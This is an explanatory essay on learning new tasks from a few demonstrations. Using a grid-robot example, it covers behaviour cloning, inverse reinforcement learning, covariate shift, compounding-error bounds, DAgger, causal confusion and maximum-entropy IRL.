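# Learning New Tasks from a Few Demonstrations, and Why the Results Stay Close to Behaviour Seen in Training

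## What it means to learn a new task from a few demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a person performs a task, a computer records the performance, and an algorithm turns the recording into a rule for acting. It is useful when doing a task is easier than describing it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. Recordings of human drivers at entry ramps already exist, but writing a scoring rule for a good merge by hand requires balancing speed against the gaps in front and behind, which may take many attempts. Researchers have also applied the approach to helicopter aerobatics, robots that move among pedestrians, and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

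The few-shot version of the problem is harder. The learner gets a handful of demonstrations of a task it has not trained on and must then perform that task, preferably also in situations the demonstrations did not include. Most of the experiments in *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (Netanyahu, Du and colleagues, 2024) use three to five demonstrations. People learn this way from an early age. How far machines can do so is hard to judge, partly because "new task" and "new situation" cover several different things.

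### A robot on a grid

A robot moves on a grid of five by five cells. Each cell is labelled (column, row), counting from the lower left, so the upper right corner, where a red ball lies, is (5, 5). The robot can move up, down, left or right by one cell, and a move against the edge leaves it where it is. A person steers the robot to the ball three times, starting from (1, 1), then (2, 1), then (3, 1). Each time, she steers it right along the bottom row to (5, 1) and then up the right-hand column. Nobody tells the robot in words what the trips are for.

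A *state* $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's cell and the position and colour of every object. An *action* $a$ is one of the four moves. The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and on this grid every probability is 0 or 1. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. A natural reward for this task is 1 for the move that brings the robot onto the red ball and 0 for everything else. The states, actions, dynamics and reward function, together with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting step by step.

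*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the eight-move trip from (1, 1) to the ball has a discounted return of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. A trip with two wasted moves has a return of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. So the best policy takes a shortest route, although the reward itself does not depend on the route.

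A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, and $D$ is the set of all demonstrations. There are two classic ways to learn from $D$. *Behaviour cloning* (BC) treats each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output, and fits a policy $\pi$ by maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions, $\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$. It needs neither a reward nor knowledge of the dynamics. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from $D$ and an MDP whose reward is missing, and looks for the reward $\hat{R}$ that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour. According to Arora and Doshi, many IRL methods repeat the same loop until the difference is small: they guess a reward, find the best policy for it, compare that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the guess. The learner then acts on a policy trained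 for $\hat{R}$.

One more definition makes "behaviour" precise enough to argue about. The *state-action distribution* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Up to a constant that makes the numbers sum to one, it is

$$\rho_\pi(s, a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

For the three demonstrations, we can find the distribution by counting their 21 moves. The move "right" from (4, 1) occurs in all three and makes up 3/21 of the moves, while "right" from (1, 1) occurs once and makes up 1/21. Only eight of the 96 possible combinations of cell and move occur (there are four moves from each of the 24 cells where the robot still has somewhere to go). Those eight are the *support* of the distribution. Sixteen cells never appear, including the whole middle of the grid.

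### Why researchers expected a reward to carry over

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave three algorithms for it. One motivation was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns skilled behaviour from an expert. Copying the expert's actions is simpler than inferring the reward behind them, but Ng and Russell argued that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ..." (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

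The grid example supports this, at least in theory. A table of the right move for every cell has 24 entries if the ball stays in its corner, and 600 if the ball can be on any of the 25 cells. The reward is one line in both cases. Suppose someone puts a block on (5, 3). A policy that repeats the demonstrator's moves drives to (5, 2), tries to go up, and gets stuck against the block. A robot that has the reward and can replan goes up column four instead and still arrives in eight moves, with no change to the reward.

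Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, argue that a learned reward transfers to new settings better than a learned policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, is likely to make the policy useless, because there is no straightforward way to revise it, but the reward remains valid. If the new setting contains extra states, the learner has to extend the reward to them, whereas it might have to discard a policy altogether. When the learner's problem differs from the demonstrator's, however, they claim only that the reward provides "a useful basis", and only if the difference is mild.

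The argument also depends on two conditions. First, the robot must get a chance to plan or practise again after the change, because a reward alone does not produce actions. Second, the reward must be right in places the demonstrations never reached. A reward for arriving at the red ball and a reward for arriving at cell (5, 5) fit the three demonstrations equally well, but if the ball moves to the upper left, only the first reward leads the robot to it. In their abstract, Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and describe it as a key issue for all three algorithms.

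### The claim and its two readings

About twenty-four years later, Netanyahu and colleagues were much less hopeful about both routes. They write that policies learned directly from demonstrations often suffer from covariate shift, and that learning via rewards is "largely limited to previously seen behavior". Covariate shift is a mismatch between the states in which a policy was trained and the states it encounters when it acts. If the robot slips from the bottom row to (3, 2), it is in a cell that appears in none of the demonstrations, so the recorded moves don't show what it should do there. The remark about rewards is more surprising, because the main attraction of a reward was that it would be useful beyond the demonstrated behaviour.

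The sentence comes from the paper's introduction, where it motivates the paper's own alternative, a search for the new task inside a generative model whose weights stay fixed. It is hedged with "often" and "largely", and its support is a citation to Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2020). The paper's review of earlier work criticizes IRL on other grounds: the inner loop of RL takes a lot of computation, the robot has to act in the environment during training, and every new task requires another round of reward learning. A method with these drawbacks can still go well beyond what the demonstrator did.

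The wording also leaves open whether the limit applies to the reward or to the policy that RL produces from it. The reward might give sensible scores only along the bottom row and the right-hand column. Or the policy might stay close to the demonstrated cells even when the reward scores other cells correctly. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

The larger ambiguity is in the word "seen". Read narrowly, it means seen in the demonstrations of the target task. The claim is then that the robot stays on or near its eight combinations of cell and move, and a robot that learns from those three trips and drives sensibly from (2, 4) to the ball is evidence against it. Read broadly, "seen" means seen anywhere in the training data, including other tasks, other scenes and recorded video. A robot might train on ten thousand trips to objects of every colour, then learn from three demonstrations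 to reach the red ball from any cell. It would be a counterexample to the narrow claim but not to the broad one, because its training data already contained driving to objects.

A policy trained by RL on an inferred reward visits many cells during trial and error that the demonstrator never entered. If this practice on the target task counts as "seen", the broad claim becomes nearly trivial for RL, because the policy has already tried most of what it ends up doing. The claim is more interesting if "seen" covers only what people supplied (the demonstrations, the earlier tasks and any instructions) and excludes the robot's own practice on the new task.

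The paper's remark about rewards is probably meant in the narrow sense, since the paper states the broad limit separately, saying that methods that pretrain on a family of tasks assume a new task is similar to those already in the family. The paper's own method also has this limit. Its listed limitations include the assumption that new concepts "lie within the landscape of training concepts".

### Kinds of novelty

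How far either claim holds depends on what is new. The contextual MDP gives a formal way to describe this. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) bases its account of systems that must perform without further training on it. A contextual MDP is a collection of MDPs indexed by a context $c$. The context stays fixed during each attempt and determines the starting state, what the learner observes, the dynamics and the reward. The set of actions is the same in every context. A tester picks some contexts for training and some for testing, and the novelty is whatever differs between the two sets. Because a reward can itself have parts and parameters, it helps to divide changes of task more finely than the formalism does.

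| Kind of novelty | What changes | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| New starting state or layout | Where things stand at the outset | The robot starts at (2, 4), or the red ball lies in the upper left corner |
| New appearance or object | What the camera picks up, or which thing plays the part of the ball | The floor is blue instead of grey, or a red cup replaces the ball |
| New dynamics | Where actions lead | The floor is slippery, and one move in five carries the robot two cells |
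| New combination or order of known parts | How familiar parts fit together | The robot has trained on reaching red and on reaching blue; the demonstrations go to blue and then to red |
| New member of a known task family | The value of a parameter | The robot has trained on reaching red, blue and green things; the demonstrations go to a yellow one |
| New skill outside the family | The structure of the task | The robot has trained only on reaching things; the demonstrations patrol the edge of the grid, round and round |

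A new layout, appearance or dynamics is new relative to the target demonstrations, because the robot must perform the task the person showed under different conditions. A new combination, family member or skill is new relative to earlier training, and the person demonstrates the same task that the robot must perform. Experiments on layouts, appearances and dynamics therefore bear mostly on the narrow claim, while experiments on combinations, families and skills bear mostly on the broad one. A single trial can mix both kinds of novelty, as when the robot has to reach the yellow object from a cell where no demonstration began.

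Combination takes two forms, which Kirk and colleagues name with terms from research on language. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts, and productivity is the ability to go beyond the length seen in training. In their example of a robot that stacks blocks, new arrangements of blocks test systematicity and taller stacks test productivity. On the grid, blue-then-red tests systematicity after training on red-then-blue, and a tour of four objects tests productivity after training on tours of two.

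For real robot arms, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, split the matter up further, into 22 axes. They start from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and change one thing at a time: the lighting, the camera position, the hidden weight of an object, the verb in the instruction. They then classify each change by whether it alters the image, the instruction or the actions that an expert would take. The last question is worth asking on the grid too. A repainted floor leaves the right move in every cell as it was, and a ball in a different corner does not. (The taxonomy omits the reordering of subtasks, because it concentrates on short tasks.)

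Their experiments support keeping the kinds of generalisation separate, mainly because success on one kind did little to predict success on another. They tested three open-source vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, after fine-tuning on 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task. Over 885 trials, the models struggled on most axes. Purely visual changes reduced performance less than changes that called for different behaviour, except for changes in camera viewpoint. The average correlation between a model's scores on two axes was 0.84 when both axes were visual and 0.02 when they came from different categories. The second figure is rough, since there were only three models and five trials per condition, and the axes that changed only the instruction barely correlated even with each other. Still, a single score for "generalisation"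 probably averages over abilities that have little to do with each other.

The border between a new combination and a new skill depends on which parts count as known. Netanyahu and colleagues count a task as more than a combination when it is not an explicit composition of the training tasks as described in words. Jumping jacks, for instance, are not "walk" plus "golf". But their new relations between objects include "diagonal to", which is close to a combination of the training relations "right of" and "above". On the grid, the patrol is a new skill if the known parts are trips to objects. If the known parts are single moves, it is a combination, and so is everything else a robot could do there. Anyone who claims that a system has gone beyond its training therefore has to name the parts it started with.

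### What a fair test requires

A fair test keeps the target task out of training, but people use "held out" in stronger and weaker senses. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses a strict sense, in which the training and test contexts do not overlap, both come from the same distribution, and the policy gets no period of adaptation. This suits a test on a new member of a task family, such as one where the tester draws colours from one palette and keeps some back. It does not suit a new skill, which comes from outside the distribution by design. Kirk and colleagues do not require the two sets to be disjoint. They describe Procgen, a suite of video games in which a policy trains on 200 generated levels and then faces the full range of levels. Arora and Doshi describe a still weaker check for inverse reinforcement learning, which withholds a few of the demonstrations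 to see whether the learner copes with states it has not met while the task stays the same.

It can be hard to establish that a task was absent from a large pretrained model's training. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by demonstrating a base task themselves, in the scene where they run the test, and measuring novelty relative to that task. This is a sensible choice, but it measures only distance from those demonstrations and doesn't establish what else the model had trained on.

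The scene must also not give the task away. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied meta-learning, where a system trains on many tasks so that it can pick up another from little data. If the system can work out the task from the test input alone, they point out, it can ignore the examples that come with each task and still do well throughout training. Suppose every training grid holds exactly one object, and the task is always to reach it. "Drive to the object" solves them all, and the demonstrations are dead weight. The robot then meets a grid with a red ball and a blue one, together with three demonstrations of going to the blue one, and it has never learned to use them. Yin and colleagues define the extreme case with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

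$$I(\hat{y}^*; D \mid x^*, \theta) = 0.$$

Here $x^*$ is the test input, $\theta$ the trained weights and $\hat{y}^*$ the system's output. Once the scene and the weights are fixed, the demonstrations $D$ do not affect the output. In some of their experiments, this left standard methods close to chance on new tasks. The usual remedy is to make the tasks *mutually exclusive*, so no single rule solves them all. On the grid, that means putting the same red, blue and green objects in every scene and varying which one the demonstrations go to.

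A system can sometimes pass even a carefully designed test without learning from the demonstrations, so a fair test also runs the same system in the same scenes without them, as a control. Netanyahu and colleagues made a similar comparison on a real robot arm, trained to push objects across a table and then tested on pushing one across the top of a book. The arm succeeded 55% of the time with a task description learned from demonstrations, and 15% with the old description of table-top pushing. The difference is what the demonstrations contributed. For a learner that starts with nothing but three demonstrations, the control is a robot that moves at random. This is still useful because it shows whether the robot could reach the corner by chance, as it eventually will if there is no time limit.

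The choice of score also matters. One common score is the generalisation gap, the average return on training contexts minus the average return on test contexts. Kirk and colleagues warn that a policy acting at random has a gap of about zero, so they recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. Counting how often the learner agrees with the demonstrator can also mislead. A robot that matches her in seven of the eight demonstrated cells but turns back at (5, 4) never reaches the ball from any of her starting points. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare the value of the learned policy with the value of the expert's, both under the true reward. This requires someone who knows the true reward, as the designer of a simulation usually does.

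Each kind of novelty adds its own test conditions. To test a new starting state, the robot should begin in one of the sixteen cells that the demonstrations missed. To test a new layout, the ball has to be outside its usual corner in at least some trials, or a robot that always heads for the upper right will pass. A test of appearance should change only how things look, and the grid should also contain a second object of another colour, so that driving to whatever is there does not count as success.

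When a test changes the dynamics, the tester has to state whether the learner may practise under the new ones. Kirk and colleagues' zero-shot setting allows no extra training in the test environment, whereas the classic argument for inferring rewards depends on the learner being able to plan or train again. Suppose a robot with an inferred reward retrains on the slippery floor and a robot with a cloned policy does not. If the retrained robot does better, some of its lead may come from the practice rather than the reward.

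A task counts as a new combination only if every part occurs in training and the whole never does, even as a stretch of some longer task. For a new member of a task family, the difficulty of the test depends on whether the held-out value lies between the training values or outside their range. A goal at (3, 3) after training on goals all around it is an easier test than a goal in a row that no training task used. A new skill is the hardest to test, because no training task may contain it, and neither may any captioned video or written instructions the model has learned from. Patrolling a perimeter is a new skill for a robot that has only driven to coloured objects, but it very likely appears in the training data of a model trained on a large share of the internet.

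## Copying the demonstrator's actions

Behaviour cloning is decades older than inverse reinforcement learning. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace it back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. The objective, written as an average over the demonstrator's behaviour, is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $\rho_E$ is her state-action distribution. (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, rewrite this as one of several ways to shrink a mismatch between two distributions.) The average runs only over states that the demonstrator visits, so whatever the policy does elsewhere has no effect on its score.

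On the grid, a rule that matches the demonstrator in the eight demonstrated cells can still choose any of four moves in each of the other sixteen, so $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, different rules get a perfect score. Some of them take the robot to the ball from every cell, and others send it in circles as soon as it leaves the demonstrated route. Which rule the robot learns depends on things outside the objective, such as the network's design and initial weights.

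### How one mistake leads to more

Once the robot has slipped to (3, 2), it has no recorded move to copy. If it arbitrarily chooses "up", it reaches (3, 3), which is even further from the demonstrated states. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A policy's outputs help determine its next inputs, so a low error rate on the demonstrator's states doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the states the policy reaches itself.

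Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the demonstrator in the state she is in at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the whole task. For a demonstrator $\pi^*$ who always does the same thing in the same state, the argument goes like this:

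1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the demonstrator and pays the same costs.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $i$ is at most $\varepsilon_i$. The chance of a mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is at most $T\varepsilon$.
3. After a mistake, the learner may pay up to 1 more than the demonstrator at every remaining step. Its expected extra cost at any one step is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$.
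4. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose the learner makes all its mistakes on the first step, with probability $T\varepsilon$, and none afterwards. Its average error per step is still $\varepsilon$, but each mistake leads to a loss of 1 on all $T$ steps, so the expected loss is exactly $T^2\varepsilon$.

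If the risk is the same at every step, the loss is smaller but still large. The figures in the table are for a 1% chance of error per step.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one error | Expected steps lost with no recovery | Expected steps lost if an error costs only its own step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 87% | 114 | 2 |

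The 63% chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, and the expected loss of 37 steps is the sum of $1 - 0.99^t$ over the hundred steps. Going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss, as the quadratic bound suggests. The growth then slows, because a learner can't lose more steps than the task has. To lose only about one step in a hundred, a learner that never recovers would have to err about once in 5,000 steps, which is one-fiftieth of the original error rate.

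### Asking about the learner's own states

The assumption of no recovery is pessimistic for many tasks. On an open grid, a move in the wrong direction costs two moves, one to make it and one to undo it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call this quantity $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. They then imagine that the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$ when the two would have acted differently, and nothing otherwise. Summed over all the possible handovers, this gives

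$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

With $u = 2$, $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expected loss is at most two steps. But $\varepsilon$ is now the learner's error rate on the states the learner itself visits, and ordinary behaviour cloning does nothing to keep that rate low.

Ross and his co-authors designed the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm to reduce this second error rate. It starts by cloning the demonstrator as usual. The robot then acts on the cloned policy, and the demonstrator gives the action she would have taken in each state the robot reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. Finally, it returns the policy that did best in validation. If the robot strays to (3, 2) in the second round, her answer for that state is in the data for the third.

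The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$. One of the resulting policies will then have an error, on the states it visits itself, close to $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. Its extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon_N$. In experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human supplied the actions, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planner supplied them.

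Even with this method, $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a wrong action is irreversible, and the quadratic growth returns. More labels also won't bring $\varepsilon_N$ down to zero if no policy available to the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's choices, a situation that *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses. The method also requires much more work from the person than giving three demonstrations. A hundred rounds of one 100-step trip each would require 10,000 answers, for states the robot reached rather than ones the person chose.

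### Long tasks and continuous actions

The quadratic bound is based on the average error per step. A learner can sometimes limit the chance of ever departing from the demonstrator during a task, which is a stronger guarantee and makes the task's length matter much less.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is the demonstrator's own, and the learner keeps any rule that agrees with every recorded action. A rule that departs from her actions at least once on a fraction $\delta$ or more of trips agrees with all $n$ independent demonstrations with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n$. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the chance that the learner keeps any such rule is at most $1000 \times 0.9^{100}$, or about 3%. Otherwise, if each trip either succeeds or fails, the remaining rules fail at most 10 percentage points more often than she does, regardless of the number of steps per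 trip.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a much more general result of this kind. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises it as showing that performance may not worsen as tasks get longer if the learner minimises the log-loss, which is the behaviour-cloning objective with its sign reversed. So the classical argument is correct as a worst case, but it doesn't prove that cloning must get worse with longer tasks.

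This guarantee is weaker for few-shot learning. With three demonstrations instead of a hundred, the same calculation at 95% confidence excludes only rules that depart from the demonstrator on more than 96% of trips. The guarantee also assumes that test trips start from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, so it doesn't cover a robot that begins at (2, 4).

Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are usually continuous. Both the quadratic bound and Foster's result require the learner to match the demonstrator's action exactly, at least most of the time. This is realistic for four moves on a grid or for the next word in a sentence, but not for the angle of a joint. Simchowitz and his co-authors give an example in which a learner estimates a function on the interval from 0 to 1, using $n$ noiseless samples. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the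 probability that it gets the value exactly right at a new point is zero, so even a nearly perfect learner would be counted as wrong at every step if only exact matches were accepted.

They then prove that small errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The result applies to any learner that returns a smooth policy whose random noise, if it has any, is the same in every state. In the systems they construct, such a learner's loss over $T$ steps can be of order $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's states, up to a fixed ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

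A one-dimensional example gives the idea. Let the state be a single number that evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is now the action, $\rho$ is 1.1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, but the learner doesn't know which. The demonstrator keeps $x$ at exactly 0, so her recordings contain no clue about $\xi$. The learner starts slightly off, at some small $x$. Near zero, any smooth policy that leaves 0 alone behaves like $u = kx$ for some number $k$, so each step multiplies the deviation by $k + 1.1$ or by $k - 1.1$, depending on $\xi$. Whatever $k$ is, one of the two is at least 1.1 in size. After 50 steps in the unlucky case, the deviation is at least 117 times as large as it was at the start.

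This toy system is unstable even without a controller, but the full proof uses a pair of two-dimensional systems that are stable without one. Each system has its own demonstrator, whose actions would destabilise the other system, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but the learner wouldn't be imitating either demonstrator.

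In simulations of such a system, a cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better than plain cloning. Action chunking, where the policy chooses several actions to carry out before observing the state again, avoided the exponential growth in error, probably because the system damps a small error before the policy can react to it. Both techniques are popular in robotics, usually because people perform the same task in several ways, but here they helped even though the demonstrator used only one.

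The theorems show that imitation can be unsafe even when error on the recorded demonstrations is low, behaviour is smooth and the system is naturally stable. They are worst-case results, and the simulations use a system built to be hard, so neither shows that a typical robot arm behaves this way. The table lists the assumptions behind each result.

| Result | Assumptions | How the loss can grow with task length |
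|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Low average error on the demonstrator's states, counted by exact matches; mistakes may be permanent | Quadratically |
| DAgger, by Ross and colleagues | The demonstrator labels the learner's states; she could recover from any single mistake at a cost that does not depend on task length | Linearly |
| Foster, Block and Misra | Log-loss; the learner can match the demonstrator's behaviour over whole trips | Sometimes not at all |
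| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable systems | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; smooth policy with the same noise in every state | Exponentially, up to a ceiling |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable systems | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; enough dimensions; any policy at all | Exponentially, up to a ceiling |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, varied demonstrations | Smooth policies; a demonstrator who corrects disturbances, and whose states spread out enough to show how | By a factor proportional to length |

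In practice, the last row means that a demonstrator who makes mistakes and corrects them can teach a robot more than one who makes none, because her recordings include the recoveries. The exponential results also apply to methods that infer a reward, as long as those methods learn only from the recordings and never act in the environment, so inferring a reward instead of copying actions doesn't help by itself.

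### Why a perfect copy is still not a new task

Suppose DAgger works perfectly, so the robot knows the demonstrator's move in all 24 cells and covariate shift is no longer a problem. If someone then moves the ball, the robot may still drive to the old corner, because her answers fit "go to the upper right" as well as "go to the ball". The same ambiguity affects rewards. The objective compares the robot's actions with hers and has no term for whether the robot reaches anything. She could label the states with the ball in its new place, and the robot would learn to go there, but only because she had supplied the new behaviour herself.

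A cloned policy can still handle some new layouts, depending on how the designer describes the state. Suppose the robot receives only the ball's position relative to itself. At (1, 1) the ball is four columns to the right and four rows up, and at (2, 1) it is three columns to the right and four rows up. In the demonstrations, the robot goes right while the ball is to the right and four rows up, and goes up when the ball is straight above. If the ball is now at (3, 5) and the robot starts at (1, 1), it goes right twice and up four times. The layout is new, but every relative position on the way occurs in the demonstrations.

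The robot's success owes as much to the designer as to the demonstrations. By leaving out absolute positions, the designer built in the fact that only the ball's position relative to the robot matters, which is a large part of the task. The rule still doesn't cover a ball to the robot's left, because no demonstration includes one. The narrow claim that a copied policy stays close to the demonstrated behaviour therefore depends on how the state is described. With a better description, the policy can work in situations that otherwise look very different from the demonstrations. Some later methods also give the policy a demonstration or an instruction as input, so that one policy can serve many tasks.

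### Copying the wrong cue

The objective also contains no information about why the demonstrator acted. De Haan and his co-authors illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions very well but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the policy itself brakes. If the designer masks the dashboard, the policy has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well. They call this failure causal misidentification, though it is now better known as causal confusion. Its characteristic symptom is that the policy performs worse when given extra information.

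Covariate shift turns this error into a failure. While the demonstrator drives, the light and the braking go together, so testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the error. Once the policy drives, its own actions determine when the light comes on, and the light no longer reliably indicates when the car should brake.

A similar problem arises in the grid if the robot can remember its previous move. The three trips contain 18 moves that follow another move, and 15 of them repeat it, so repeating the previous move matches the demonstrator's move in 83% of these cases. But a robot that starts at (1, 1), moves right and then follows this rule will drive to (5, 1) and push against the edge forever.

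de Haan and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. One group of policies received the previous action as an additional input. For the games, this was a small number printed in the corner of the screen. A control group received random noise in its place or, in the games, the original picture. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the control policies approached the expert's performance, whereas the others needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action had the lower prediction error and the worse score.

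They also point to driving results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had more collisions, although those counts varied a lot.

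As a remedy, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes training one network on randomly masked inputs, so that it contains a policy for every possible guess about which inputs matter. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ such guesses. The learner then narrows them down, either by asking the expert about states where the policies disagree or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Either way, the learner has to obtain information that was not in the recordings, because passive observation generally can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. The paper reports that this approach needs far fewer expert queries than DAgger.

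Other researchers have looked for remedies that need only recorded data. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action, which it describes as a widespread source of trouble for policies that see recent observations, and its method trains without acting in the environment. *GABRIL* (2025) still treats causal confusion as a common problem for cloned policies. It records where the human demonstrator was looking, which the actions don't show, and uses this during training to steer the policy towards the relevant parts of the image.

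### Changes in the scene

A cloned policy can also fail on its very first step, before any error has had time to compound, simply because the scene looks different. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) measures the generalisation gap in loss rather than return, as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

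the expected loss over everything the robot might meet, minus its average loss on the $n$ recorded examples. Here $X$ is what the robot observes, $Y$ the correct action, $f$ the policy and $\ell$ the loss. The gap can be large when the recordings leave parts of $\mathcal{P}$ uncovered, as they commonly do in robotics, and three demonstrations leave nearly all of it uncovered.

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) examined which changes in a scene cause the gap for robots that handle objects using cameras. In more recent tests by Gao and colleagues (2025), most purely visual changes had a milder effect, which fits the cloning objective.

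Repainting the table leaves every recorded action correct, so the policy only has to ignore the new colour. When an object moves, the recorded actions become wrong, and the loss doesn't indicate how they should change. A new camera viewpoint, the exception in those tests, falls between these two cases. The arm should move exactly as before, but the same position on the table now appears elsewhere in the image, so a policy that has learned to map image positions to arm movements may reach for the wrong spot.

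## Rewards learned by matching demonstrated behaviour

A cloned policy gets no guidance about the states its own mistakes lead to. Methods that infer a reward avoid this problem by letting the learner act, comparing the states it visits with those the demonstrator visited, and rewarding it for reducing the difference. They handle compounding errors much better than cloning does, often with only a few demonstrations. But a learner rewarded for resembling the demonstrator has no obvious reason to do anything the demonstrator didn't do, which is the basis for the claim that such rewards are limited to previously seen behaviour.

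### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

A single reward can have many optimal policies. On the grid, 70 different shortest routes lead from (1, 1) to the ball, and a reward for reaching it doesn't distinguish between them. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, removes this ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator picks routes at random but picks better routes exponentially more often. If the dynamics are deterministic and we ignore discounting, the probability of a trip $\tau$ is

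$$p_\theta(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward. Trips with the same total reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trip about 2.7 times as likely.

The algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the direction of each adjustment as

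$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

an average over the demonstrations minus an average over the trips the model itself predicts. Suppose the reward is a table with a separate number for each combination of cell and move. The adjustment to each number is then the demonstrator's average use of that move per trip minus the model's. A number goes up if she makes the move more often than the model does, goes down if she makes it less often, and stops changing when the two frequencies are equal. The procedure therefore finishes only when the model behaves as she does.

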